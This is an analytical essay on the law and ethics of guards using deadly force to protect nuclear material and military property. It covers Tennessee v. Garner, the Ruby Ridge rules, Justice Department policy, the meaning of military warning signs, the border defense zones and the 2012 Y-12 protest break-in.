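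Suppose instead that an honest employee is moving an empty container and an alarm goes off by mistake. Frowe's "practical" account judges whether an act is permissible from the defender's point of view, but judges liability by the facts. It could therefore permit the guard to shoot an employee who had done nothing to lose his right to life. Steinhoff replies in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"* that she has invented a problem, because standards based on the facts can guide action too. Whoever is right, the employee's family would have a complaint that a thief's family would not.

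Suppose that one in a hundred stolen military rifles is used to kill one person. Stealing one rifle then leads to 0.01 expected deaths, and killing the thief is plainly disproportionate unless there is some sign that he means to use it. If a stolen shoulder-fired missile has a one-in-50 chance of bringing down an airliner with 200 people aboard, the theft leads to four expected deaths. The Pentagon's category of inherently dangerous property covers both weapons, but the mass-casualty argument supports deadly force only for the missile, so the category is probably too broad in including single rifles.

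### Clear categories instead of calculation

A guard at a vault has a few seconds to act and cannot know whether the chance of a bomb is one in 700 or one in 70,000. The practical case for the exceptions is that officials can weigh the risk beforehand and list the objects for which it clearly justifies shooting. The guard then only has to judge, from what he sees, whether someone is taking the material and whether anything else will stop him.

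A fixed list of the property guards may shoot to protect also restrains them. A guard who can shoot whenever the expected deaths seem high enough could talk himself into shooting a hiker. If he may shoot only to stop theft from a vault, he could not justify that unless the hiker threatened somebody. The rule therefore protects people outside the vault from guards who misjudge the risk, as well as protecting the public from bombs. It also gives thieves and employees notice, though a man with a stolen key may be too drunk or confused to understand it.

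Under the rule, guards will kill some people in cases where the reasons for it don't apply. Officials could accept this if such deaths were rare. Suppose that over several decades guards have to shoot 20 apparent thieves, only one of whom was stealing for a capable group. If he had an even chance of escape, then with Bunn's probability of 0.28 and a toll of 100,000, the shootings would prevent 14,000 expected deaths and include 19 mistaken or unnecessary killings. That is a strong lesser-evil justification. But if only one in 20,000 shootings stopped a real plot, the rule would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

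Quong's work contains something close to a rule-based defense, but it doesn't go as far as the guards would need. He thinks careful driving is justified as a practice because of its overall benefits, so nobody has a right that others refrain from it. A careful driver whose car goes out of control is not liable to be killed. One might similarly argue that if guarding plutonium is a justified practice, nobody has a right against a guard who follows the rules. But drivers don't aim at pedestrians, whereas a guard who mistakenly shoots an honest employee treats him as someone without a right to life. Quong thinks a person who makes that kind of mistake can be liable himself.

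A good rule can therefore excuse the guard without showing that the dead employee had no right to live. Getzler explains in *Use of Force in Protecting Property* that some common-law jurisdictions treat killing with excessive force as murder, while others reduce it to manslaughter because the killer has made a "grievous miscalculation". When the government has weighed the risks, it should bear most of the responsibility for a mistake. In 1985 the Energy Department promised its contractors an agreement on the guards' legal defense. If it justifies shooting as the lesser evil, it should also promise to pay the families of innocent people whom guards kill.

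The categories work best as a minimum requirement for shooting. Part 1047 roughly follows this approach for a theft in progress, requiring both that the material be on the list and that there be an extreme necessity. A warning then gives a thief who doesn't know what he is taking, a frightened technician or an honest employee with an empty container a chance to stop.

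## Shooting a fleeing thief and the limits set by the Constitution

Officials can list the thefts they consider dangerous enough to justify shooting, but a U.S. court may disagree. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, and shooting a suspect to stop him is a seizure. A guard can therefore follow his agency's rule and still violate the Constitution. The leading case concerns the shooting of a boy who had taken ten dollars and a purse.

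### Tennessee v. Garner

The facts come from the Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). At about 10:45 p.m. on October 3, 1974, two Memphis police officers answered a call about a prowler. A woman on her porch told them she had heard glass breaking next door. Officer Elton Hymon went behind the house, heard a door slam and saw someone run across the yard to a six-foot chain-link fence. With his flashlight he could see the suspect's face and hands. He saw no weapon and was "reasonably sure" the suspect was unarmed.

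Hymon called out "police, halt". When the suspect, Edward Garner, started to climb the fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. Hymon was wearing heavy boots and equipment and did not think he could catch Garner on the other side. Garner, an eighth-grader, was 15 and weighed about 100 or 110 pounds. He died on the operating table.

Tennessee let an officer use "all the necessary means" to arrest a felony suspect who fled after a warning. This was the common-law rule, which let an officer kill any fleeing felon he could not otherwise catch. Garner's father sued, and in March 1985 the Court held, 6–3, that the statute was unconstitutional when applied to an apparently unarmed suspect who was not dangerous. An officer may shoot a fleeing suspect only if that is necessary to prevent his escape and the officer has probable cause to believe that he "poses a significant threat of death or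 serious physical injury" to the officer or others. The officer must also give a warning where feasible.

Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, weighed the suspect's interest in his life against the government's interest in arresting him. He wrote that killing a suspect is a "self-defeating" way to bring him to trial. Most police departments had already abandoned the common-law rule. In a 1982 survey, only 7.5 percent of department and city policies explicitly let officers shoot any fleeing felon, and 86.8 percent explicitly did not. White also thought the reasons for the rule no longer applied, because it dated from a time when nearly all felonies carried the death penalty and officers, who had no handguns, could kill a suspect only in a close struggle that endangered them too.

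Tennessee's best remaining argument was that a man who breaks into a house at night is dangerous. White agreed that burglary is serious but denied that it is "so dangerous as automatically to justify" deadly force. He noted that the FBI classified it as a property crime and that only 3.8 percent of burglaries between 1973 and 1982 involved violence. He added that an armed burglar would be a different case.

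Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that 3.8 percent came to 2.8 million violent crimes, and that burglars committed three-fifths of the rapes that happened in homes. White answered that burglars' large share of those rapes does not mean that a burglar is likely to be a rapist. O'Connor also thought Garner could have saved his life by obeying the order to halt. That is true, but it is also true of anyone shot while running from the police, including a shoplifter.

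### Theft of something that could kill

Hymon fired only to prevent an escape and never claimed to be saving the purse, so the Court did not decide whether an officer may shoot to stop a theft in progress, or whether the answer changes when the stolen object could kill people.

The Fourth Amendment still covers a thief whom a guard shoots inside a vault, but some of White's reasoning would not apply. White argued that killing a suspect defeats the purpose of arresting him, but a guard who kills the thief still keeps the plutonium in the vault. White also weighed the suspect's life against the harm of letting a criminal go unpunished, whereas a plutonium thief's escape may cause many deaths.

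A court would then have to decide what "significant threat" means. On the rough guesses in the previous section, a plutonium thief who gets away has about a 0.28 percent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, about a fourteenth of the 3.8 percent that White considered too low to make burglars automatically dangerous. White's figure isn't directly comparable, because it counts violence during burglaries, not afterwards. Still, the plutonium thief looks less threatening than Garner did unless the court considers how many people might die as well as how likely harm is.

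The Supreme Court has since given some support to considering the number of possible victims. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), it upheld a deputy's decision to ram a speeding driver's car after weighing how many people were at risk and who was to blame for the danger. But those people were on or near the road during the chase, whereas the plutonium thief's victims might die years later.

### Declaring a class of thefts dangerous in advance

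The Energy Department's footnote on fleeing thieves, published four months after *Garner*, describes their offenses in almost exactly the words of the Court's test. The only real difference in the Code of Federal Regulations version is "bodily harm" in place of "physical injury". The department's preamble cited *Garner*, but the idea may not have come from the Supreme Court. The department had proposed the rule eight months before the decision, and a federal appeals court had already applied a similar test to the Garner shooting in 1983, relying on the *Model Penal Code*.

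Under the department's footnote, however, the theft is enough to justify deadly force, whereas *Garner* requires an officer to have reason to think that the particular suspect is dangerous.

Tennessee had tried something similar. O'Connor's dissent described its statute as a "legislative determination" that shooting in the specified circumstances would protect the public, but the majority still struck it down as applied to Garner. A federal agency can hardly settle the question in a footnote if a state legislature cannot settle it by declaring all fleeing felons dangerous.

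The department's position is nonetheless better than Tennessee's, because its rule covers a far narrower class of offenses and *Garner* itself allows some inference from a suspect's crime that he is dangerous. An officer may shoot to prevent escape if he has probable cause to believe that the suspect committed a crime involving "the infliction or threatened infliction of serious physical harm", even if the suspect has since thrown away his gun. The department in effect treats plutonium theft as such a crime. But an employee who quietly pockets a piece of the metal has not hurt or threatened anyone, unless the theft itself counts as a threat.

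A list of objects is also easier to apply than the distinction between felonies and misdemeanors. An officer, as White noted, can't know the precise value of stolen goods, which may determine whether the thief is a felon, but a guard knows which vault he is guarding. O'Connor complained that the majority had not told the police which objects in a suspect's hands would justify shooting. The department's rule at least settles that question for nuclear weapons and material.

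A court would probably treat the footnote as expert evidence about what stolen plutonium can do, and then decide for itself whether the particular shooting was reasonable. It would very likely side with a guard who shot one of a gang escaping with enough plutonium for a bomb. A guard who shot a known employee running off with 50 grams would have a much weaker case, since the police could have arrested the employee at home later.

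### Judging the whole encounter

*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the reasonableness test to all force the police use in an arrest or other seizure. Officers had injured a diabetic man after he aroused suspicion by hurrying out of a store. Under *Graham*, a court must consider the severity of the crime, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to anyone's safety, and whether he is resisting or fleeing. It must judge the force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, not with hindsight, and allow for how quickly officers must decide.

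In a plutonium theft, the crime is severe and the thief may be running, so any argument would probably center on how immediate the threat was. Courts judge the use of force from the officer's viewpoint, so a guard who reasonably mistakes an empty container for a full one does not violate the Fourth Amendment by that mistake alone.

Some courts looked only at the moment of a shooting until the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Deputy Roberto Felix had stopped a driver, Ashtian Barnes. According to Lexipol's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects 5th Circuit's 'Moment-of-Threat' Rule*, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the car as Barnes tried to drive away, and killed him with two shots. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered only the two seconds that Felix spent on the doorsill, so it ignored his decision to jump there.

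The justices unanimously rejected that approach, according to SCOTUSblog's *Barnes v. Felix*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that courts must consider the "totality of the circumstances", with no time limit. The Court left open whether an officer's role in creating the danger counts against him.

The decision could help or hurt guards at a nuclear site. A court that looked only at the last two seconds might see an unarmed man with his back to the guard. If it looked at the whole encounter, it would also see the alarm, the vault and the warnings the man ignored. But it could equally ask why the guards had left a gate open or let a known thief reach the parking lot.

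### Ruby Ridge

In *Harris v. Roderick* (1997), the Ninth Circuit ruled against officials who had written special rules for a single operation. The case had not yet gone to trial, so the court had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true.

In August 1992, deputy marshals went to arrest Randall Weaver near his cabin at Ruby Ridge, in northern Idaho. A deputy marshal and Weaver's 14-year-old son died in the gunfight that followed. The FBI sent its Hostage Rescue Team, whose standard rules allowed agents to kill only someone who posed an immediate risk of death or great bodily harm. For this operation, FBI and Marshals Service officials wrote new rules, under which agents "could and should" kill any armed adult male near the cabin. Famous Trials' *The FBI's Standard Rules of Engagement* reproduces a version with more conditions. Before the FBI announced itself, agents were to shoot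 an armed man only if they could avoid endangering children. After the announcement, they could shoot any armed adult who was not trying to surrender.

The next day Lon Horiuchi, an FBI sniper, shot Weaver in the back as he reached for the latch of the shed where his son's body lay. Weaver, his daughter and Kevin Harris, who lived on the property, ran for the cabin. Horiuchi's second shot killed Weaver's wife, Vicki, who was holding the door open with a baby in her arm, and wounded Harris. A jury later acquitted Harris of murdering the deputy marshal and of all other charges, and he sued the officials involved.

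The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects officers from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. The Ninth Circuit denied it to Horiuchi and to the officials who Harris said had written the rules. It called the rules a "shoot-on-sight edict" because they let agents kill men who were threatening nobody and did not require a warning. Horiuchi also argued that Harris would have been more dangerous inside the cabin. The court replied that agents could not kill a man just because he might be hard to get out again, when they could bring him to justice by slower means. Similar reasoning would apply to a thief whom guards have cornered in a vault and who cannot hurt anybody from inside.

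In 1979 an appeals court did grant Hymon, the Memphis officer, qualified immunity because he had relied in good faith on a Tennessee statute that no court had yet struck down. Nobody at Ruby Ridge in 1992 could plausibly say that the law was unclear, because *Garner* was seven years old by then and the FBI's standard rules reflected it.

A guard who followed the Energy Department's rule would be closer to Hymon's position than to Horiuchi's. The rule went through public comment, has been in force since 1985, and requires extreme necessity and, if feasible, a warning. It applies to someone who takes or tries to take nuclear material, whereas the Ruby Ridge rules applied to men who were merely carrying guns around their own home. Even so, both rules let a person fire without deciding whether his target is threatening anyone, and the Ninth Circuit did not excuse the officials who had made that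 decision for Horiuchi.

The court also summarized the law as allowing an officer to shoot to kill only if the suspect poses an immediate threat, or if he is fleeing and his escape "will result in a serious threat of injury". Read literally, this would allow a guard to shoot a plutonium thief who was running away but not one who was still collecting the material. The judges were not thinking about thieves of that kind, and a later court would probably not apply the sentence so strictly.

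### The Justice Department's policy

The Justice Department, which includes the FBI and the Marshals Service, has no exception for dangerous property in its deadly force policy. Its *Use of Deadly Force* (1995), issued three years after Ruby Ridge, allowed deadly force only against someone who posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. An officer could shoot a fleeing suspect only if the suspect had committed a felony involving serious injury or the threat of it and the escape would put someone in imminent danger.

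The policy made an exception for prisons. If no lesser force seemed sufficient, an officer could shoot a prisoner escaping from a secure institution without any evidence that the prisoner himself was dangerous. Once the prisoner was beyond the prison and its immediate surroundings, the ordinary rule applied again. Like the Energy Department's rule, the exception was based on an advance judgment that a whole class of people was dangerous, but the Energy Department's rule has no such geographic limit.

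The Department of Justice did not explain why it left out property. Its *Commentary Regarding the Use of Deadly Force in Non-Custodial Situations* (1995) explains that the department deliberately stopped short of what the Constitution allows. It also tells officers never to use deadly force on mere suspicion of a crime, "no matter how serious". The department probably omitted property because its agents mostly investigate and arrest people and seldom guard vaults. An exception for property would mostly have come up in ordinary thefts, where the law doesn't allow deadly force anyway.

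The Department of Justice updated the policy in 2004 and again in May 2022, after several notorious police killings and a ban on chokeholds in most situations (Chappell, 2022). The version in the Justice Manual's section on deadly force, which the department last updated in January 2025, forbids officers to use deadly force "solely to prevent the escape of a fleeing suspect" (Department of Justice, 2022). Under the policy, officers also should not use deadly force against someone who threatens only himself or property, unless he poses an imminent danger to people "in close proximity".

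| Rule | Thief who has threatened nobody, theft in progress | The same thief, running away |
|---|---|---|
| *Tennessee v. Garner* | Not decided | Only if he probably poses a significant threat of death or serious injury |
| Justice Department, 1995 | No, unless he poses an imminent danger | No, because his felony did not involve injury or a threat |
| Justice Department, current | No, unless he poses an imminent danger | Not solely to stop his escape |
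| Energy Department | Yes, for nuclear weapons and for material where Category II or more is present | Yes, after the same thefts |
| Pentagon | Yes, for vital assets and inherently dangerous property | No, because his offense did not involve injury or a threat |

Suppose an Energy Department guard and an FBI agent are chasing a man who has stolen five kilograms of plutonium. The guard may shoot if nothing else will stop him, but the agent must first find that he poses an imminent danger. The 1995 commentary helps the agent by calling "imminent" an "elastic" term that depends on the circumstances, but its examples involve a suspect with a gun within reach or one running to get a gun. The words "in close proximity" are harder to satisfy if the plutonium is going to another city. The agent's best argument is that stealing plutonium isn't a threat "solely" to property, so the sentence containing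 that word doesn't apply, but he would still need an imminent danger under the general rule.

A bill that Representative Grace Meng introduced in February 2026 would make the department's approach law for federal officers generally. According to congress.wiki's *Uniform Standards for Federal Law Enforcement Act of 2026* (2026), it would forbid deadly force against someone who threatens only property. It could override the nuclear exceptions, depending partly on whether its definition of a federal officer covers the guards, most of whom are contractors. Congress had taken no further action on the bill after its introduction.

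### Whether the courts have tested the exceptions

The leading decisions, *Garner*, *Graham*, *Harris* and *Barnes*, all concern police work, and none tested the exceptions for nuclear material or vital assets. A lower court may have ruled on a shooting under those exceptions, but none of the four decisions relies on such a ruling. The Justice Department's 1995 commentary notes that many questions in its policy had never come up in reported decisions, partly because courts can often resolve a lawsuit without deciding whether the force was wrongful. Steve Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, told Craig in *Americans Have Never Had Less Recourse for the US Government Violating Rights* that it is now harder than at any time in American history to sue federal officers for violating constitutional rights.

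The closest Supreme Court case dates from 1906. According to Reason's *A State Assault Case Against an ICE Agent Could Illustrate the Limits* (2026), the Court let Pennsylvania proceed with a murder case against two soldiers. They had allegedly killed a man after he surrendered, and he was suspected of stealing copper from a federal arsenal.

### Prosecution by a state

The soldiers' case depended on what lawyers now call Supremacy Clause immunity. The clause makes federal law supreme over state law, and since *In re Neagle* in 1890 courts have read it as protecting federal officers from some state prosecutions. As Vladeck described the test to Craig, the officer must have been carrying out his federal duties, and his actions must have been a necessary and reasonable way of performing them. He can usually move the case to federal court, but state lawyers still prosecute him under state law,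 and the President cannot pardon him if he is convicted.

This immunity has limits. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit let Idaho prosecute Horiuchi for killing Vicki Weaver (summarized in Punch and Jurists, *Idaho v. Horiuchi*, 2001). A newly elected county prosecutor then dropped the case.

The question returned in January 2026, when immigration agents shot several people in Minneapolis. Vice President JD Vance claimed that one of the agents had "absolute immunity". But the lawyer Robert McNamara said in CBS News' *Does ICE agent in Renee Good's shooting have "absolute immunity"* that the agent would have to persuade a federal judge that the shooting was reasonable and necessary to his duties. Prosecutors in Minneapolis later charged two other agents, one for allegedly firing through the front door of an occupied home and the other for allegedly pointing his gun at motorists. As of November 19, a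 judge had not decided whether to move the second agent's case to federal court, according to RadarOnline's *Trump Administration's Top DHS Lawyer Pushes Back as States Move to Prosecute* (2026).

A federal agent who shot a plutonium thief during a convoy robbery could cite the Energy Department's rule as proof that stopping the theft was part of his duty. He would still have to show that shooting was necessary and reasonable. If the thief had already put the container down and raised his hands, the agent would be in much the same position as the soldiers at the arsenal. If the shooter were a contractor's guard at a plant, a court would also have to decide whether he counts as a federal officer.

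## What "use of deadly force authorized" signs mean

Many American military installations post signs on their fences that read "Use of deadly force authorized". The signs give notice that entry is a crime, which helps prosecutors convict trespassers, but they do not give guards any additional grounds to shoot, and a guard may not shoot someone merely for walking past one.

### The wording

The usual Air Force sign starts with "WARNING" and the kind of area. Below that, it says that entering without the installation commander's permission is unlawful, citing section 21 of the Internal Security Act of 1950, now 50 U.S.C. 797. Another line says that people inside and their belongings are subject to search.

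The Department of Defense's *UFC 3-120-01* (2003), an Air Force sign standard that Pentagon-wide editions have since replaced, set the layout for signs on the boundaries and doors of controlled and restricted areas. It put "WARNING" and the line about deadly force in red and everything else in black. The letters of "WARNING" were 62 millimeters high and those of the statute citation 9 millimeters. The line about deadly force therefore stood out far more than the citation, although only the citation has a legal function.

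Other signs don't mention deadly force. Fort Riley's *Restricted Area Warning* (1978), an Army poster for a storage site in Kansas, prohibits unauthorized entry, photographs, notes, drawings and maps, and makes everyone who enters liable to search. A Navy version in *Signs and Posting of Boundaries*, on TPub, a website that reproduces military manuals, has "KEEP OUT", a search clause and the statute. The guards at Fort Riley could still defend themselves, and under the Pentagon's 1969 directive they could probably also shoot to protect vital property. Guards' authority to use deadly force does not depend on whether a sign mentions it.

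Each service prescribes its own signs, the Air Force through its installation security instruction and the Army through Regulation 190-13. Practice varies even within a service. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Conflicting Signs Standards* said that restricted areas at its civil works sites need some identifying notice, but that the standard Army warning sign suited only some of them.

### The crime behind the sign

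Congress passed section 21 in September 1950 as part of a law aimed mainly at communists. The section made it a misdemeanor to violate a military security order, including orders on removing people from defense property. The current version, *Penalty for violation of security regulations and orders* in the U.S. Code, punishes anyone who "willfully violates any defense property security regulation". The commander must post the order "in conspicuous and appropriate places", and the sign meets that requirement.

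The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* for the Defense Logistics Agency, which runs military supply depots, allow an official to issue a security order by sign alone. The sign must then cite the legal authority and give the title of the official who issued the order, which helps explain why these notices read like legal documents.

A different statute, 18 U.S.C. 1382, covers entering a military installation for an unlawful purpose. It also covers going back after an officer has removed someone or ordered him to stay out. The Energy Department has its own trespass rule, 10 CFR part 860. The maximum penalties are modest:

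| Law | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 797, violating a security order | One year in jail and a $100,000 fine |
| 18 U.S.C. 1382, entering or re-entering a military installation | Six months and $5,000 |
| 10 CFR part 860, Energy Department property without a fence or other barrier | $5,000, no jail |
| 10 CFR part 860, Energy Department property inside a fence or other barrier | One year and $100,000 |

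The Code of Federal Regulations' *Trespassing on Department of Energy Property* (part 860) applies only where the department has posted a notice of the prohibitions and penalties. It prohibits unauthorized entry and bringing in weapons or dangerous materials. The notice doesn't have to mention deadly force to be legally effective, because the department regulates deadly force separately, in parts 1047 and 1049. A line about deadly force on a sign only warns people about those rules.

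The department's plan of May 29, 2026, to put expiry dates on its regulations apparently covered part 860, because a June 2026 copy of the part links a new section to an amendment published the same day. If the version still pending took effect, the ban on trespassing at bomb plants could eventually lapse.

### Why entry alone is not a ground for shooting

Guards enforcing a commander's orders under the 1950 act still have to follow the Pentagon's directive on force, which does not include trespass among its grounds for shooting. One could argue that the act lets a commander authorize shooting at trespassers, since section 21 as enacted covers orders "otherwise providing for safeguarding" property. But the act only makes it a crime to disobey such orders, punishable by a fine or jail.

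A sign that cites only a commander's authority does not show that the President has designated the property behind it as a vital asset. A commander can declare a restricted area around almost anything that needs protection. The term "restricted area" can still cause confusion, because the directive's examples of vital assets include certain designated restricted areas.

The sign also leaves out who may use deadly force, against whom and when. For guards at the oil reserve, deadly force is "authorized only under exigent circumstances" to protect people, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of arrest authority*. Police officers on any city street are authorized to use deadly force in the same conditional sense.

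Crossing a marked boundary changes what a guard may reasonably believe. Someone who has climbed a fence next to a sign is less likely to be lost, and if he has also ignored a shouted order, he is less likely to be confused. A sign can't replace the oral warning that the directive requires when the situation permits, however. The closer the intruder gets to a missile or a vault, the fewer less forceful ways there are to stop him. A court that looks at the whole encounter, as *Barnes v. Felix* requires, would take all of this into account. These facts don't by themselves amount to a theft or a threat, but they can help a guard recognize one sooner.

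### Controlled, limited and exclusion areas

The Army divides restricted areas into three kinds by how close a person inside is to the protected item. A controlled area is the outer zone, open only to people with business there. In a limited area, someone moving about freely could reach the item, so escorts or further barriers must prevent this. In an exclusion area, being inside counts as access to the item. At a weapons depot, the surrounding land might be a controlled area, the fenced yard a limited area, and the inside of the bunker an exclusion area.

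The Air Force, by contrast, treats controlled areas and restricted areas as separate categories, with the more important assets in restricted areas. According to an Army course text that TPub reproduces, the Army's signs say "RESTRICTED AREA" at every kind of restricted area, so they don't help a stranger tell which kind it is.

The distinctions matter mostly to guards. An intruder in the outer zone still has to get past fences and locked doors, so shooting him to protect what is inside would almost never be necessary. An intruder in the bunker may be about to take a warhead, but even there his presence alone does not meet the Pentagon rule's requirement of actual theft or sabotage.

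### A hiker on a test range

Suppose a man hiking in the desert at dusk walks onto an unfenced missile test range, passing about 100 meters from a sign without noticing it. He may not have committed a crime, because a court may require proof that he knew he was on military land.

*United States v. Lopez-Gonzalez*, a May 14, 2025 order available on FindLaw, is the best recent discussion of this. It concerned a migrant in a military zone in New Mexico. Magistrate Judge Gregory Wormuth held that the government need not prove that a trespasser knew about the security order, but must prove, under both section 797 and section 1382, that he knew he was entering the military area. Otherwise, Wormuth reasoned, a driver on a public road through a base would be guilty if he was on his way to commit a crime in the next town. To show that someone knew from a sign, the government could offer evidence of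 its wording, size and height, the spacing between signs, how close he came to one, and the light. Most of these factors favor the hiker. A fence would have made the case against him much stronger.

Two guards in a truck see him a mile from the nearest building. They drive up, identify themselves and order him to stop. He puts up his hands and says he is lost. They check his identity, search his backpack, and either escort him out or hold him for civilian police. An officer may also give him a written order not to return. If he comes back the next week, he can hardly claim ignorance, and section 1382 makes the return itself a crime.

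If he runs instead, the guards may chase, tackle and handcuff him. They may not shoot, because his offense is at most a misdemeanor that hurt nobody.

Suppose he then runs towards a locked shed that holds shoulder-fired missiles. The guards may suspect that he was never lost. They should try to get between him and the shed, but he has not stolen anything while it stays locked. If he breaks in and comes out with a launcher, a guard may fire if doing so is reasonable and nothing less is likely to stop him. If he aims a pistol at the guards at any point, they may shoot in self-defense, as they could have on the public side of the sign.

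### The military zones on the Mexican border

Since April 2025 the government has posted signs on a lot of land that holds little or no property vital to national security. The Defense Department took control of 109,651 acres along the New Mexico border from the Interior Department for three years, made them an extension of Fort Huachuca, an Army post in Arizona, and called them a national defense area. By August 2026 there were six such areas, in New Mexico, Arizona, California and Texas, according to CBS News' *Justice Department expands military's power to detain migrants accused of trespassing*.

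The border zones were meant to let soldiers detain migrants. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids the military to enforce civilian law, but a commander may protect his own installation, so a migrant who crosses into one of these zones becomes a trespasser whom soldiers can hold for the civilian authorities. In October 2026 three nonprofit groups sued over the New Mexico zone. They argue that no statute allows the government to create one, and that the Pentagon historically used such areas only temporarily, to protect people or property after accidents and emergencies (Military Times, *Military takeover of New Mexico borderlands challenged in court*, 2026). Most of the border zones surround desert, unlike a cordon around a crashed bomber with a warhead aboard, which would surround something on the Pentagon's list.

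Making the land an installation therefore gave soldiers a reason to arrest people but no new property to defend with deadly force. The Air Force's current instruction, *Arming and Use of Force* (2025), covers security duties at all Defense Department installations. Troops detailed to agencies such as the Border Patrol instead follow mission-specific rules approved by the Secretary of Defense and the lead agency, and they always keep the right of self-defense. A migrant walking north is not stealing or sabotaging anything, so a soldier guarding the zone would need some other justification to shoot him. In practice, that would nearly always be a threat to somebody's life.

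On August 14, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that soldiers may also arrest trespassers who have just left a zone. It based this on a commander's traditional power to protect his installation. The opinion sets no legal precedent, and a power to arrest does not include a power to shoot someone who runs. A migrant who flees back across the boundary has still committed only a misdemeanor.

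Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed in May 2025 that migrants faced up to ten years in prison on the combined charges, according to KSL's *US military zones on Mexico border sow legal confusion*. For someone with no earlier offense, the maximum sentences are one year under section 797, six months under section 1382 and six months for illegal entry, or two years in total.

ProPublica counted at least 4,700 migrants charged with trespass since April 2025, and found that prosecutors or judges had dropped or dismissed those charges in 60 percent of resolved cases. But TRAC's *Penalty for violation of security regulations and orders*, a compilation of federal records, lists 2,832 convictions in the fiscal year to May 2026. TRAC probably sorts cases by their leading charge, so a defendant who pleaded guilty only to illegal entry may still appear under section 797. That would also explain why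 TRAC counts only 47 prosecutions under section 1382, although the government often brings charges under both sections together.

Not everyone accepts Wormuth's reading of the law. A November 2025 filing in West Texas, posted by the defense lawyers' association NACDL (2025), contains the argument that a defendant can act "willfully" without knowing that the land is military.

The signs are weak evidence of knowledge. They measure 12 by 18 inches, and ProPublica's reporters had trouble reading them in daylight from more than a few feet away. At one dirt lot in Sunland Park, New Mexico, a soldier told the reporters they were outside the zone, and the next day a Border Patrol agent told them the lot was inside it. The Army later published a map that left the lot out. At a fence near Tornillo, Texas, a soldier said he was "not at liberty to discuss" where the zone was. The zones' boundaries were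 still hard to establish in December 2026, when *Mapping the Militarized Border* (Meyer, 2026) described adding the zones to a public map.

This uncertainty also matters for the use of force, because a man's presence in a zone whose boundaries confuse even the people patrolling it is little evidence that he intends any harm. A guard can infer much more from finding someone inside a double-fenced missile site.

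## How guards have treated protesters and intruders at nuclear sites

In the best-documented American case, an 82-year-old nun and two men aged 57 and 63 got through several fences around bomb material to protest. Most of the guards on duty failed to notice them. The first guard to reach them never drew his gun, although a guard who finds someone that close to bomb material has good reason to suspect theft or sabotage.

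### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. Schlosser's *Break-In at Y-12* (2015) put the amount in its main storage building at about 900,000 pounds, far above the Category II threshold for using deadly force against a thief. About 500 officers, equipped with armored vehicles and Gatling guns, had authority to use lethal force in the "Protected Area" around the building.

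At about 2:30 a.m. on July 28, 2012, Megan Rice, a Catholic nun, and Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, both Army veterans, got out of a car at a church near the plant. All three belonged to Plowshares, a loose movement of Christian pacifists who break into weapons sites and do mostly symbolic damage. They had planned the trip for more than a year and did not want to steal anything. Carrying flashlights, backpacks and three hammers, they crossed a wooded ridge and cut through the plant's boundary fence, which had no sensors. Three more fences surrounded the storage building, and these had sensors. By 4:29 a.m. the activists were through the last one, and 75 feet of asphalt separated them from the building's wall, according to Literary Hub's *What Happens When You Break Into America's Nuclear Bomb Factory*.

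They sprayed slogans on the building, hung banners and crime-scene tape, splashed blood and struck a corner of the wall with the hammers. The damage came to about $8,000. When a guard finally drove up, they offered him bread and read him a message about turning weapons into "real life-giving alternatives".

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) explains how they got so far. The sensors worked, and alarms went off. An officer posted inside the building, right next to the point of entry, looked for the cause with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for that purpose. The camera showed the intruders, but he missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the window or gun port beside him. Officers who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work,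 because workmen often turned up at night without notice. (Plant officials replied that there was a procedure for approving such work, and the investigators could not reconcile the two accounts.)

A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. The plant had not classed its cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait. At a September 2012 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the department's security chief said that one of two broken cameras could have been fixed just by resetting a tripped switch. Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, said at the same hearing that squirrels and other animals set off so many false alarms that the guards had become numb to them.

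Before finishing the building in 2008, the government had also dropped plans for an extra barrier around it that would have slowed an intruder down. Several officials gave the budget as the reason. After the government told the plant to plan for less security funding, the guard contractor ended nightly patrols of the interior.

### The guard who kept his gun holstered

Kirk Garland, who had guarded nuclear sites for 30 years, was the first to reach the activists. According to the Inspector General, he stayed in his vehicle answering a supervisor's phone call and noticed the three only when they walked up and "surrendered". He then let them wander around and take things from their backpacks. He did not keep his gun out of their reach, and he failed to cover an arriving supervisor who was putting on protective gear.

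Garland disputed much of this. He told Oak Ridge Today that he was alone with the activists for three to five minutes, that they followed his spoken orders, and that he had called for backup. He kept his gun holstered "mainly because of their age", and said he would have acted differently if one of them had pulled a knife. He said his employer also accused him of turning his back on them. Rice told the Project on Government Oversight, which published *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, that he never took his eyes off them. She was not a neutral witness, since she believed he had saved her life by not escalating (Longreads, *The Prophets of Oak Ridge*, 2013).

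Garland was clearly right not to shoot. Nobody was in danger, nobody was taking uranium, and the three intruders were doing what he told them. According to Garland, the August 10 termination letter from his employer, WSI Oak Ridge, cited his failure to take immediate control of the intruders, not his decision to hold his fire. A guard can point a rifle at three people, order them to lie down and keep them away from their backpacks without using deadly force. That would have been a reasonable precaution, because he had not searched the bags and could not know what was in them.

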